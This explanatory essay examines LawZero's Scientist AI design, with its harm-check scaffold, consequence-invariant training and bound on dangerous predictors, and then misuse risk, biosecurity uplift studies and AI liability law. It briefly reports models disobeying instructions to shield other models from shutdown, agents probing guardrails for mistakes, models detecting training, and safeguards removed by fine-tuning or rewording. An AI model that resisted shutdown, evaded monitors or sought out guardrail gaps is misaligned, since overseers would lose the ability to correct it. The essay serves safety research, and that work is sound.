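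LawZero thinks chatbots pick up unwanted goals from learning to imitate people, who have goals, and from developers then rewarding them for answers that people like. Bengio told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that imitation probably matters a good deal, because some models have disobeyed instructions to protect other models from shutdown. Protecting another model doesn't obviously help a model with its own task, but people often protect others like themselves. The Scientist AI addresses imitation with a different way of recording human text, and reward with a training signal that ignores the effects of the system's answers.

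### One note through the system

Suppose a nurse in the emergency department writes "not urgent" about a patient who needs an interpreter. The triage program learned to reproduce judgements like this one. The Scientist AI's training data would instead record that the nurse at the door wrote on 4 March that the patient was not urgent. This is a *communication act*, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place, and it is true even if the nurse was wrong. A second form, *factual syntax*, marks direct measurements, the output of programs and proved statements, so the patient's blood pressure would be entered as a plain fact. Bengio and colleagues call this sorting *contextualisation*. They specify what it must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm.

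The system treats whether the patient's case really was urgent as a *latent variable*, an unknown that it estimates. During training, a component called the Explainer generates statements that might account for the note. These always include the statement that the note is true. Another might be that the nurse cut the questions short because no interpreter was free. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and training favours the probabilities that best account for all the records together.

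Some invented figures show what this could achieve. Suppose 20% of patients with these measurements are seriously ill. When nurse and patient share a language, nurses write "not urgent" about 10% of the seriously ill patients and 80% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a patient with this note is seriously ill is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 3%.

When the patient needs an interpreter, nurses write it about 60% of the seriously ill patients and 90% of the others, so the chance is

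(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%.

A predictor that had learned these rates would correct much of the bias that the triage program copied. It could learn them only if later tests or deaths showed which patients had really been ill. If the records contained only nurses' opinions, the predictor could not distinguish a healthy group of patients from one whose illness the nurses had underestimated.

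Contextualisation should also weaken the effect of repetition. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas the Scientist AI would mostly learn more about the people who make it.

A doctor who wants the probability that a patient is seriously ill asks in factual syntax, because the answer to a question in the other form would only predict what a nurse would write. The predictor can answer immediately, or the system can average the predictor's answers over several sets of explanations from the Explainer. The Explainer doesn't have to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to one side in a court case, whose arguments can be self-serving as long as an impartial judge evaluates them.

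A scaffold then decides whether to release the answer. It asks the predictor for the probability of a harmful event H, which the designers have specified, if the system gives this answer (p₁) and if it gives none (p₀). It compares the two on the scale of log-odds:

Δ = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

The scaffold withholds the answer if Δ reaches a set threshold. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user receives only the word "noprediction". If the risk of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7. Because Δ is measured in log-odds, the check is strict about rare disasters. An answer that doubles a risk from 1 in a million to 2 in a million gives a Δ of 0.69.

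This check assumes that silence is the cautious choice. In an emergency department it may not be, because a doctor who gets no warning might send a seriously ill patient home. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such settings need a separate analysis.

### What the training may not reward

*Consequence-invariant training* never rewards or selects a system for what its outputs cause in the world. The Scientist AI's training may use only a fixed set of past records and a *prior*, the probabilities the system starts with before it has any data. The training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the records by Bayes' rule.

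Bengio and colleagues apply the ban to the training objective, the rule that updates the weights and the choice among saved versions of the network. This clearly rules out training on users' ratings. It also rules out rewarding the system for forecasts that come true after its release, because a forecaster can improve its record by changing events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Rewarding expected future accuracy is forbidden too, because a system trained to be right for years to come could have a reason to mislead people into giving it more computing power, or to make the world simpler.

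Bengio and colleagues let developers add the observed effects of one predictor to the data for the next, as ordinary records, but forbid them to choose between predictors by their effects. A developer could easily break this ban without touching the training code. Companies normally keep whichever version of a product their customers prefer, and this selects a predictor for its effects on customers. Krueger and colleagues showed, using a predictor with two stored numbers, that selection among versions can produce manipulation even when ordinary training on the same measure does not. If several companies sold such predictors, customers' purchases might select among them by their effects even if no developer did.

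The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and the harm check depends on that ability. Training scores these forecasts only by how closely they match the posterior, regardless of whether the forecast event is good or bad.

Bengio and colleagues also give the idea a mathematical form, based on swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely. Their example is the number described earlier, which moves up or down under the influence of published predictions. Let b(z) be the predicted probability of an upward step from position z, minus one half. If up and down are mirror images, a predictor with no stake in the outcome must satisfy

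b(−z) = −b(z).

A predictor that steers the number towards 10 from both sides breaks this rule, as does one that always pushes it up. A predictor that steers it towards 0 satisfies the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap themselves. The rule excludes a goal only if some symmetry of the world would turn that goal into a different one.

They prove that the ideal posterior has this property. They require it of the training process rather than of every predictor along the way, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors. This requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they leave open exactly how the mathematical condition relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

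### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training that never rewards a harmful goal might still produce one by accident. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem limits the probability of this:

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind its own harm check would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit the designers set, compared with a system that never answers. To define the two factors, one sorts all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far each one is from the posterior. *R_shell* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' weights are random. *C_bad* is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction within a band.

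If R_shell were 1 in a trillion and training multiplied the dangerous fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in a billion. If training could multiply it by a trillion, the bound would be 1, which gives no protection.

The proof is short. Whichever band training has reached, the dangerous fraction there is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands is too. This holds at every step of training, which is useful because real training stops before a network matches the posterior. But with a finite number of bands, some value of C_bad always satisfies the definition, because no fraction can exceed 1. The theorem would therefore apply even to training meant to produce dangerous predictors, but C_bad would then be too large for the bound to be useful. How useful the theorem is depends on whether C_bad and R_shell are small, which Bengio and colleagues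 argue for but do not prove.

For R_shell they rely on the coordination argument, that serious harm needs many errors to fit together. An appendix adds some geometry. In the simplest case, a predictor's errors form an arrow that points in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. On average, a share r = m/d of the arrow's squared length lies in the harmful dimensions. If danger requires a larger share v, its probability is at most

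exp(−dD/2), where D = v log(v/r) + (1 − v) log[(1 − v)/(1 − r)].

If d is 10,000, m is 100 and danger requires a share of 10%, the probability is below 10⁻³¹³. If d is 100 and m is 1, the same shares give an upper limit of about 1 in 1,400. The result therefore depends heavily on how many independent ways a network can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect this number to be huge because the predictor answers a huge number of questions. They allow for errors with a shared cause, which make the number smaller, by using an "effective" number of dimensions, but nobody has measured this for a predictor of this kind.

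They argue that C_bad is small because training receives no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if something that affects it, such as the steepness of the loss, happened to correlate with danger. They expect the logarithm of C_bad to grow with the number of errors that must fit together, which they take to be far smaller than d. If that logarithm were 100, C_bad would be about 10⁴³, and multiplying it by 10⁻³¹³ would still give a negligible probability, even after some smaller corrections. In the case with 100 dimensions, however, a C_bad of 1,400 would already make the bound useless.

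Researchers also can't estimate R_shell in the bands that matter by creating random networks and counting the dangerous ones. The bound depends on what fraction of the random networks that happen to be accurate would be dangerous, but no sample will contain an accurate one. A network that guessed at random on 10,000 yes-or-no questions would get them all right with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰.

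### What the bound leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that a single predictor acquires a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, harmful uses of accurate answers, and agents built on top of the predictor. They leave open what happens when several predictors influence one another.

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm, so it doesn't guarantee that the data are good enough to reveal a hazard. For example, if ambulance crews report fainting only by word of mouth, those reports are missing from the data, and a predictor can match the posterior and count as safe while patients die. The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the answers.

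Another assumption is needed because the risks from answers that each look harmless can add up. Suppose the scaffold withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 or more, and releases 1,000 answers that each fall just short of that threshold. If their effects add, the odds increase by a factor of almost e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a risk of 1 in a million becomes about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that whoever deploys the system must check, or assume, that even the ideal posterior would stay within the overall limit.

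### Goals that arise by accident

The oldest objection to a design like this is that a network might become an optimiser with its own objective, as Hubinger and colleagues feared, even if it was never trained to have one. Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound holds whatever causes the errors. An inner optimiser would have to produce the same rare pattern of false safety judgements as any other dangerous predictor, and each false judgement would move it further from the posterior and raise its loss. Because a few hundred false judgements among billions of answers would hardly change the average loss, Bengio and colleagues require questions about harm to make up at least a fixed share of the training.

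In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) used the game of Go to illustrate how rare goals are. If 1 move in 100 is good and a win takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet programs that win at Go exist, because their training rewarded winning. Rarity therefore gives little protection once training favours the rare outcome, so C_bad is the more important of the two factors.

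Emergent misalignment suggests that training can push a model towards a rare pattern without anyone intending it. In GPT-4o, a single internal feature affected many answers at once, and errors might become coordinated by accident in the same way. LawZero could reply that GPT-4o had learned to speak as the characters in its training text, and that contextualisation is meant to prevent this. That is plausible, but a predictor that understands people must also represent malicious ones. Whether training could link those representations to the predictor's factual answers is an empirical question.

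### Beliefs that words may not capture

A network may also contain knowledge that its answers leave out. A model that has learned only from human statements might represent the truth internally and still answer as a person would. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge *eliciting latent knowledge*.

LawZero's partial solution is to express the unknowns in ordinary language. The Explainer has to state its reasons in sentences, the predictor gives each sentence a probability, and these probabilities contribute to the final answer. Training would penalise a reason that merely sounded good, because it would be inconsistent with the system's other probabilities. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could still hold beliefs that no sentence expresses.

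In his talk, Bengio claimed a weaker property that he considers sufficient for safety. With enough data and computing power, the predictor's highly confident answers would be right, though it might fail to reveal something it could work out. A scaffold can use this property by treating any doubt about harm as a reason to withhold an answer. But the property holds only in the limit and concerns typical questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be confidently wrong on rare questions.

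The meaning of the sentences might also shift during training, so that "this drug is safe" comes to mean something closer to "experts would call this drug safe". When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he named this problem. He had arguments that the shift shouldn't happen, but could not completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the sentences keep the meaning an ordinary language model would give them.

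### Learning causes without experiments

Critics have objected that a system that never acts cannot learn cause and effect. Suppose hospital records show that patients who received a certain drug died more often. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may have given it to the sickest patients, and more records of the same kind might never show which explanation is right.

Bengio answers in the 80,000 Hours interview that the predictor can learn from other people's experiments and from records of what any agent did and what followed. The data would include randomised trials, which separate the two explanations. Where the data don't separate them, the predictor averages their predictions. If one theory implies that 90% of patients will survive, another implies 50%, and both are equally likely, it predicts 70%. Fornasiere and colleagues stress that the predictor has no drive to find out which theory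 is right.

People who want to find out which theory is true can use the predictor to choose an experiment. Suppose a trial would have a 90% chance of success if the first theory were true and a 10% chance if the second were. On average, running it would remove 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty between them. A trial with the same chance of success under both theories would remove none. Bengio wants a scaffold to rank experiments this way while the harm check excludes dangerous ones. This answers the objection for the system as a whole, but the system then selects actions to gain information. That goal is in code that people can read, as LawZero intends, and the 2026 theorem does not cover it.

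### Turning the predictor into an agent

A short loop of code can turn an honest predictor into an agent, as it can with other tools. The loop uses the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then carries out the most likely one.

An honest answer could also lead to an agent less directly. Someone might ask which plan is most likely to cure cancer, and the best plan might be to build an autonomous AI to search for a cure. The predictor would have no goal of its own here, and its estimate might be accurate. The harm check would flag the plan only if the designers' definition of harm covered what such an AI might do and the data revealed the danger.

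A contextualised system can still imitate people. Bengio and colleagues argue that asking it how probable each possible next word is would recover ordinary text prediction, so a user could have it write a swindler's letter one word at a time. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore limit the public to factual questions and bar questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD in the user's position.

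Bengio accepts that people will build agents from the predictor, and he plans to do so himself. He told 80,000 Hours that his earlier presentations had put too much weight on systems without agency, since the world is demanding agents. The difficulty is that an agent can search for the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly approves 1 harmful action in 10,000, and an agent tries 10,000 of them with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets through is

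1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Bengio agrees that no imperfect guardrail can withstand an agent trained to defeat it. He proposes using one network both to estimate harm and to choose actions, and training the part that chooses actions to avoid cases where the harm estimates are unreliable. He believes similar mathematics will give this agent the same kind of guarantee. This is still a research plan, and the rare questions on which a predictor is confidently wrong would be the hardest for the agent to avoid.

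*AI Safety* (2026) gives the Scientist AI the more modest role of one component in a larger system. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor could forecast the consequences, while independent verification and operational controls would add further protection.

### Rivals that use agents

Even if the design works, developers may prefer agents that are cheaper or more capable. Bengio thinks the Scientist AI could be more capable than current models, because it reasons in steps that the predictor checks and because understanding causes should help it in unfamiliar situations. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, doubted this because companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods.

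Using the predictor as a guardrail avoids part of this problem, because companies could keep their agents and add it as a check. Bengio agreed that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing power required, though he thinks a specialised one might need less. A weaker guardrail would also need less, but a clever agent might fool it. An agent built entirely on LawZero's principles would need about as much computing power as the leading models. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and Bengio said it could not train such a system alone.

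LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. This may be true of the predictor's training, but in use, a guardrail that withholds answers whenever it is uncertain will block some that are harmless and useful, and a company may lose customers to a rival that blocks fewer.

### Experimental evidence

No published experiment tests at scale the central claim that this kind of training produces a highly capable predictor without hidden goals. The one experimental paper on LawZero's list of publications studies existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity in different ways while it processed a particular sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these types of disturbance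 during training, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained. This matters for safety tests in general, but it doesn't show whether the Scientist AI would work.

Bengio described two kinds of test to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would use the new method to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch, then compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether deception declines as training continues. Fine-tuning costs much less but loses the mathematical guarantee, because the model has already learned to imitate people. In early work, most of the openly available models that LawZero tried got worse at standard benchmarks after even slight fine-tuning of any kind, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks. This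 makes it harder to tell whether the new method itself reduces capability.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest a way to refute their argument. Researchers could train many predictors, group those with nearly equal loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, or that training had multiplied the dangerous fraction. Finding none would be weaker evidence, since a predictor that gives false safety judgements on a few hundred particular questions will look honest when tested on others.

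## How much harm can a tool without goals do through misuse or accident?

LawZero's safety argument leaves out harmful uses of accurate answers and mistakes that come from poor data, and both can happen with any tool.

Suppose a hospital clerk has access to a chatbot that searches patient records. He asks it for elderly patients who live alone, are often confused and have recently sold a house. The chatbot returns an accurate list, and the clerk uses it to cheat them out of their money. This is misuse. The chatbot did what its user wanted, and the harm fell on the patients, the hospital and the firm that built the chatbot. If a doctor asks the same chatbot about a patient's allergies and it leaves out penicillin, that is an accident, and the error benefits nobody. Making the chatbot more accurate would help prevent the accident, but it would also give the clerk a better list.

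### People who supply the plan

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking concerns systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the consequences of gaining power. But a person can supply the planning and the understanding. For example, an intelligence agency might have a system that is better than any human at breaking into computers and writing persuasive messages, but never does anything unasked. The agency's officers would choose the targets, decide when to act and when to lie low, and change course when someone discovers them. If the system were capable enough, they might seize control of a country or do worse, even though the system has no goals. This kind of catastrophe could also come sooner than one that requires an autonomous machine, because the system only has to be highly capable.

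Stuxnet, a computer program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is a small precedent for harm done with a tool that has no goals of its own. It sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. People spent years planning the attack and gathering the intelligence it needed.

One could object that the officers and their system together meet all three conditions, so Carlsmith's argument applies to the pair and the example supports the view that serious opposition needs a goal. This seems right, since the officers want a result and find new routes to it when someone blocks the old ones. But a developer still can't prevent this kind of harm by building AI without goals, because the goal belongs to the officers, whom the developer doesn't control.

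It also matters in practice whether the goal belongs to a person or to the machine. Police and export controls can act on people, whereas nobody knows how to guarantee that a machine will not acquire goals. People who direct a system have to communicate, spend money and move equipment, which leaves traces. One person can direct only a few systems at once, so criminals have the same reason as companies to let a system act alone.

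A tool can reduce the number of people a plot requires, which makes the point about traces weaker than it looks. Suppose a plot needs ten accomplices, and each has an independent 10% chance of going to the police. The chance that none of them does is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a tool that simply answers questions replaces nine of them, the chance rises to 90%, because the tool can't have second thoughts and report the plot.

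General AI systems differ in some ways from nuclear weapons, which also have no goals, though a sceptic might say that both pose the old problem of dangerous technology in the wrong hands. One AI system might help with break-ins, propaganda and scientific research, and anyone who has its weights can copy it for almost nothing. How much these differences matter depends on how the developer releases the system. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests and cut off a user, but if it publishes the weights, it can do neither for copies that other people run.

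### Evidence from chemistry and biology

Much of the research on catastrophic misuse concerns chemical and biological weapons. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI program for generating molecules could propose new, highly toxic ones. Such a program has no preference between medicines and poisons, and the people who run it decide which to look for. But proposing a molecule is much easier than making it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) similarly argue that biological weapons require laboratory skills and equipment that most people who might want an AI's help cannot get.

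Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for sequences linked to dangerous proteins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether openly available AI design programs could disguise such proteins by rewriting their sequences. They generated more than 75,000 variants, and the screening software did not catch them reliably. They then developed a patch with four DNA companies that greatly improved detection, but the software still missed a small fraction, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

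The study measured whether software recognised the sequences, not whether the redesigned proteins would work. The design programs did nothing to get around the patch, because they have no goal that depends on whether an order goes through. But a person who wanted a dangerous protein might keep looking for variants that the patched software misses, so the screening companies have to prepare for an opponent who adapts, even though the design programs do not.

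In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help novices. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

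Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. So few people finished that the trial could not measure the effect on completion precisely, and the results are compatible with anything from language models cutting the completion rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. The group with models did get further, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

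The effect was much larger on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

One explanation for the difference is that advice cannot replace practical skill. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another, based on a review of the conversations from the trial. The models had often given wrong advice, including on a step that required no laboratory skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about the models available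 now.

Zhang also found that language models working alone often did better than novices who used them. The person may then be the weaker part of the pair, as in advanced chess, where human mistakes came to decide games. If so, someone misusing a model would do better by leaving more of the planning to it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Some developers of specialised biological tools withhold details of how the tools work, partly to limit misuse. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can re-create such tools from the limited public information. Where they can, keeping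 a dangerous tool private offers less protection, because someone with a capable agent could build a copy.

### Obedience and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that success in aligning AI could make misuse more likely. They mainly consider future systems that surpass humans at almost every intellectual task, and call such a system aligned with a group if its goals match the group's. Nobody could rely on a badly misaligned system to carry out a long plan, including a harmful one, but a system aligned with a few people would carry out their plans even if everyone else suffered.

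The training methods that companies use today can similarly both help and harm. Training on human ratings makes a model more helpful and honest, which also makes it more useful to a poisoner. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users regularly find wordings that get past these refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove the refusals altogether. A government that controlled a developer could use the same methods to give a model whatever aims it wanted.

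Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse is inevitable. A system aligned with everyone whose interests matter would have no outsiders to harm, though in practice particular people would still control its training. The risk also depends on whether the system keeps following its principal when the principal's goals change. If it does, a misuser can redirect it at every step of a plan. If it only matches the goals the principal had during training, it is harder to misuse but may later drift into misalignment. They admit that much of this is speculative. Part of it also applies to any technology, since an unreliable system is of little use to anyone, whether their aims are good or bad.

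One objection to keeping AI as a tool is that making it less agentic may reduce the risk of misalignment but raise the risk of misuse. A very capable agent with the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed most of the time, while a system without goals cannot resist intentionally. The objection applies mainly to very advanced systems, because present-day agents are easy to misuse too.

The firm could still train the hospital's chatbot to refuse the clerk's request, and the refusal would be a fixed disposition with no goal behind it. But the clerk could then ask separately for patients who live alone, patients with memory problems and patients who have changed address, and compare the three lists himself. Each request would look like ordinary office work. To stop him however he asked, the chatbot would have to work out what he was doing and choose its answers to prevent it, which would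 be adaptive opposition to the clerk. A chatbot that reliably resists bad users therefore needs some of the goal-directedness that designers of tools try to leave out, and the hospital would have to trust it to oppose only the right people.

Developers and hospitals can instead guard against misuse from outside the chatbot, so the chatbot itself doesn't need the goal of preventing it. Shah and colleagues recommend watching for attempts to access dangerous abilities, limiting the most powerful models to approved users, and protecting the weights from theft. At the hospital, a manager could review unusual searches and give clerks access only to the records they need.

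### Mistakes without an adversary

Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety sorts harms by who, if anyone, intends them:

- *Misuse*: a user has the system cause harm that its developer did not want. The user is the adversary.
- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly causes such harm, in the broad sense of "knowingly" that also covers a learned bias. The AI is the adversary.
- *Mistakes*: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. The main cause is the complexity of the world.
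- *Structural risks*: harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues say that these areas overlap and do not cover everything. The *International AI Safety Report* has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts both unreliable answers and loss of control as malfunctions, so a missed allergy falls in the same category as a system that evades its operators. DeepMind's version puts the two in separate categories.

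According to Shah and colleagues, mistakes are easier to contain because nobody is trying to cause them. In their example, an AI agent runs a power grid without knowing that one line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. Faults like this don't change to avoid detection, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against them. Shah and colleagues say it has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, partly because they count harm as severe only if it significantly harms humanity. For AI mistakes, they recommend more capable systems, separate checks on a system's actions, release in stages, and keeping AI out of situations where the stakes are extreme.

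The reasoning is sound for a single power line, but a tool with hundreds of millions of users is harder to test. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. The figure does not mean that ChatGPT made them ill, and many would have been ill anyway. But if a chatbot tends to agree with whatever people tell it, its agreement could seriously hurt them.

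Suppose the developer first releases a new version to 1,000 randomly chosen users. The chance that none of them belongs to this group is

0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 50%.

The developer would need about 4,300 users for a 95% chance of including even one case, and one case would hardly show whether the chatbot had made things worse. Releasing the chatbot in stages catches common faults, but to catch a rare one, the developer has to suspect it beforehand and look for the people it affects.

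Errors are also more likely to coincide when everyone relies on the same tool. Suppose 10,000 doctors each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong about the dose of a certain drug. About 100 of them will be wrong, and the number will almost never reach 200. Now suppose they all follow one program, which has a 1% chance of being wrong. The average number of mistaken doctors is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that none are wrong and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are. Human mistakes seldom add up to a disaster partly because people make different ones, and a shared tool removes that protection. However, a single correction to the program reaches all 10,000 doctors at once.

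A mistake is easier to correct when there is no adversary, but it isn't necessarily easier to find. A new training target removed most of the bias in the American health-risk score, for example, but only after researchers with unusual access had exposed the problem.

It is hard to say how often tools make harmful errors. Hilbert cites a combined analysis of 151 audits in which roughly 8–10% of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful, and argues that reported harms are a minimum because nobody tracks them systematically. Unreported cases would raise the total number of harms. But researchers tend to audit programs and subjects where they expect trouble, so the audits' percentage could be too high for recommendations in general, and "potentially harmful" is a broad category.

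None of this refutes DeepMind's claim about harm to humanity as a whole. Bad advice to hundreds of thousands of people is grave, but it is not a catastrophe on that scale. The claim would be harder to defend if hospitals, banks and power companies all depended on one model and it failed everywhere on the same day. To keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, someone would then have to notice that many ordinary uses had together created such a situation.

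### Gradual loss of human influence

Some harms might not involve a mistake by any system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a scenario from Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that doesn't require any AI system to seize power. Competition and failures of coordination lead people to gradually hand over control to AI, until society's institutions no longer respond to what humans want.

To see how, suppose that ten hospitals use triage programs and also pay doctors to assess some patients independently. Each hospital could save $1 million a year by ending these assessments. But the assessments also help all ten hospitals discover errors in their programs, so each hospital that stops costs every hospital, itself included, $200,000 a year. A hospital that stops is better off by

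$1,000,000 − $200,000 = $800,000,

whatever the others do. If all ten stop, each saves $1 million and loses 10 × $200,000 = $2 million, so each ends up $1 million a year worse off. The doctors' judgement has also disappeared from the system, and with it the hospitals' best means of noticing that anything is wrong. Testing the triage programs would not have revealed the problem, because the programs did not change.

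DeepMind would class this as a structural risk. Shah and colleagues leave such risks out of their plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't supply. The harm is hard to contain even though there is no adversary here either. Engineers can fix a mistake when somebody has both the authority and a reason to fix it, but a hospital that restored its assessments on its own would bear most of the cost while its rivals shared the benefit.

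The hospitals might even show something like adaptive opposition. If a regulator required a doctor's approval for every ranked list, a hospital under financial pressure could comply by giving the doctor ten seconds per list. If the regulator then set a minimum time, the hospital could assign its least experienced doctors. The hospital's managers would find these workarounds to balance their budgets, not to reduce human control.

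Tools slow this process down because a person still has to take each action and can start paying attention again. Agents act without even the ten-second approval. The scenario only describes a direction things might take, and nobody knows how fast people would give up control or how often they would take it back after seeing the results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social measures are more likely to work against a gradual loss of control than a sudden one. They expect that easing the race between companies and countries would reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment.

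### Responsibility without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew. In the United States, for example, a public figure suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a company could defeat such a claim by pointing out that its chatbot has no intentions, it could escape liability by replacing its staff with software.

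In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose to close this gap with objective standards, which assess conduct regardless of the actor's state of mind. The law already applies such standards to people. A driver who injures someone is liable for negligence if a reasonable person would have driven more carefully. Where a rule does require an intention, Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The people and companies behind the program would be liable. "Agent" in their title has its legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, which a program can do without being goal-directed.

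The law often asks about people's intentions because, if speakers were liable for every false statement, many would keep quiet about matters the public needs to hear about. The law accepts some harm to protect their freedom to speak. This reason for leniency does not apply to a chatbot, which has no such freedom to protect and will not keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a neighbour's crimes, and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin would compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it was never checking facts. A court would ask whether the developers took reasonable care in choosing the training material, testing for false accusations, filtering them out and warning users. Different companies may have trained the model, fine-tuned it and offered it to the public, and each would owe a duty that fits its part.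 If the user sought damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not they were true, the law would treat that as the user's malice. Developers would also have to guard against foreseeable misuse.

This approach gives sensible results in both of the hospital's cases. The clerk who cheated patients acted intentionally, so ordinary fraud law covers him, and the court would ask only whether the hospital had taken reasonable care over who could search the records. In the case of the triage program, the court would ask whether a careful firm would have trained on old staff scores without checking them for bias, and whether a careful hospital would have noticed the results sooner. It could answer both questions without establishing whether the program had goals.

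*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) objects that Ayres and Balkin follow a "duck test", treating software as a legal agent because it looks and acts like one. The objection does little to weaken their main proposal, because negligence and product liability apply to companies whether or not their software counts as an agent.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, go further towards treating AI conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which autonomous systems kept pursuing goals and developed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. Their proposal suits a system like Mythos 5 better than it suits a scoring formula. But objective standards can handle both, since courts already apply them to people, who have intentions. A system's goals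 would still affect what counts as reasonable care. For example, a company might reasonably rely on testing for a program with a fixed bias, but not for one that adjusts its behavior to the tests.

Hilbert instead looks for intention in the people behind the system. Someone has to choose the training objective before training begins, and others choose the data, where people will use the system, and how to monitor it. Hilbert would trace these choices and hold each person or company responsible according to how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. In practice this comes close to Ayres and Balkin's approach, because developers seldom intend the harm and most cases will depend on what the developer should have foreseen.

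American courts have begun to examine such choices. In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a judge held that the law that protects platforms from liability for other people's posts does not cover their own design decisions, such as beauty filters and features that maximise engagement. The jury found that Meta and Google themselves had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" and awarded punitive damages. The case did not depend on whether the companies' ranking programs had goals.

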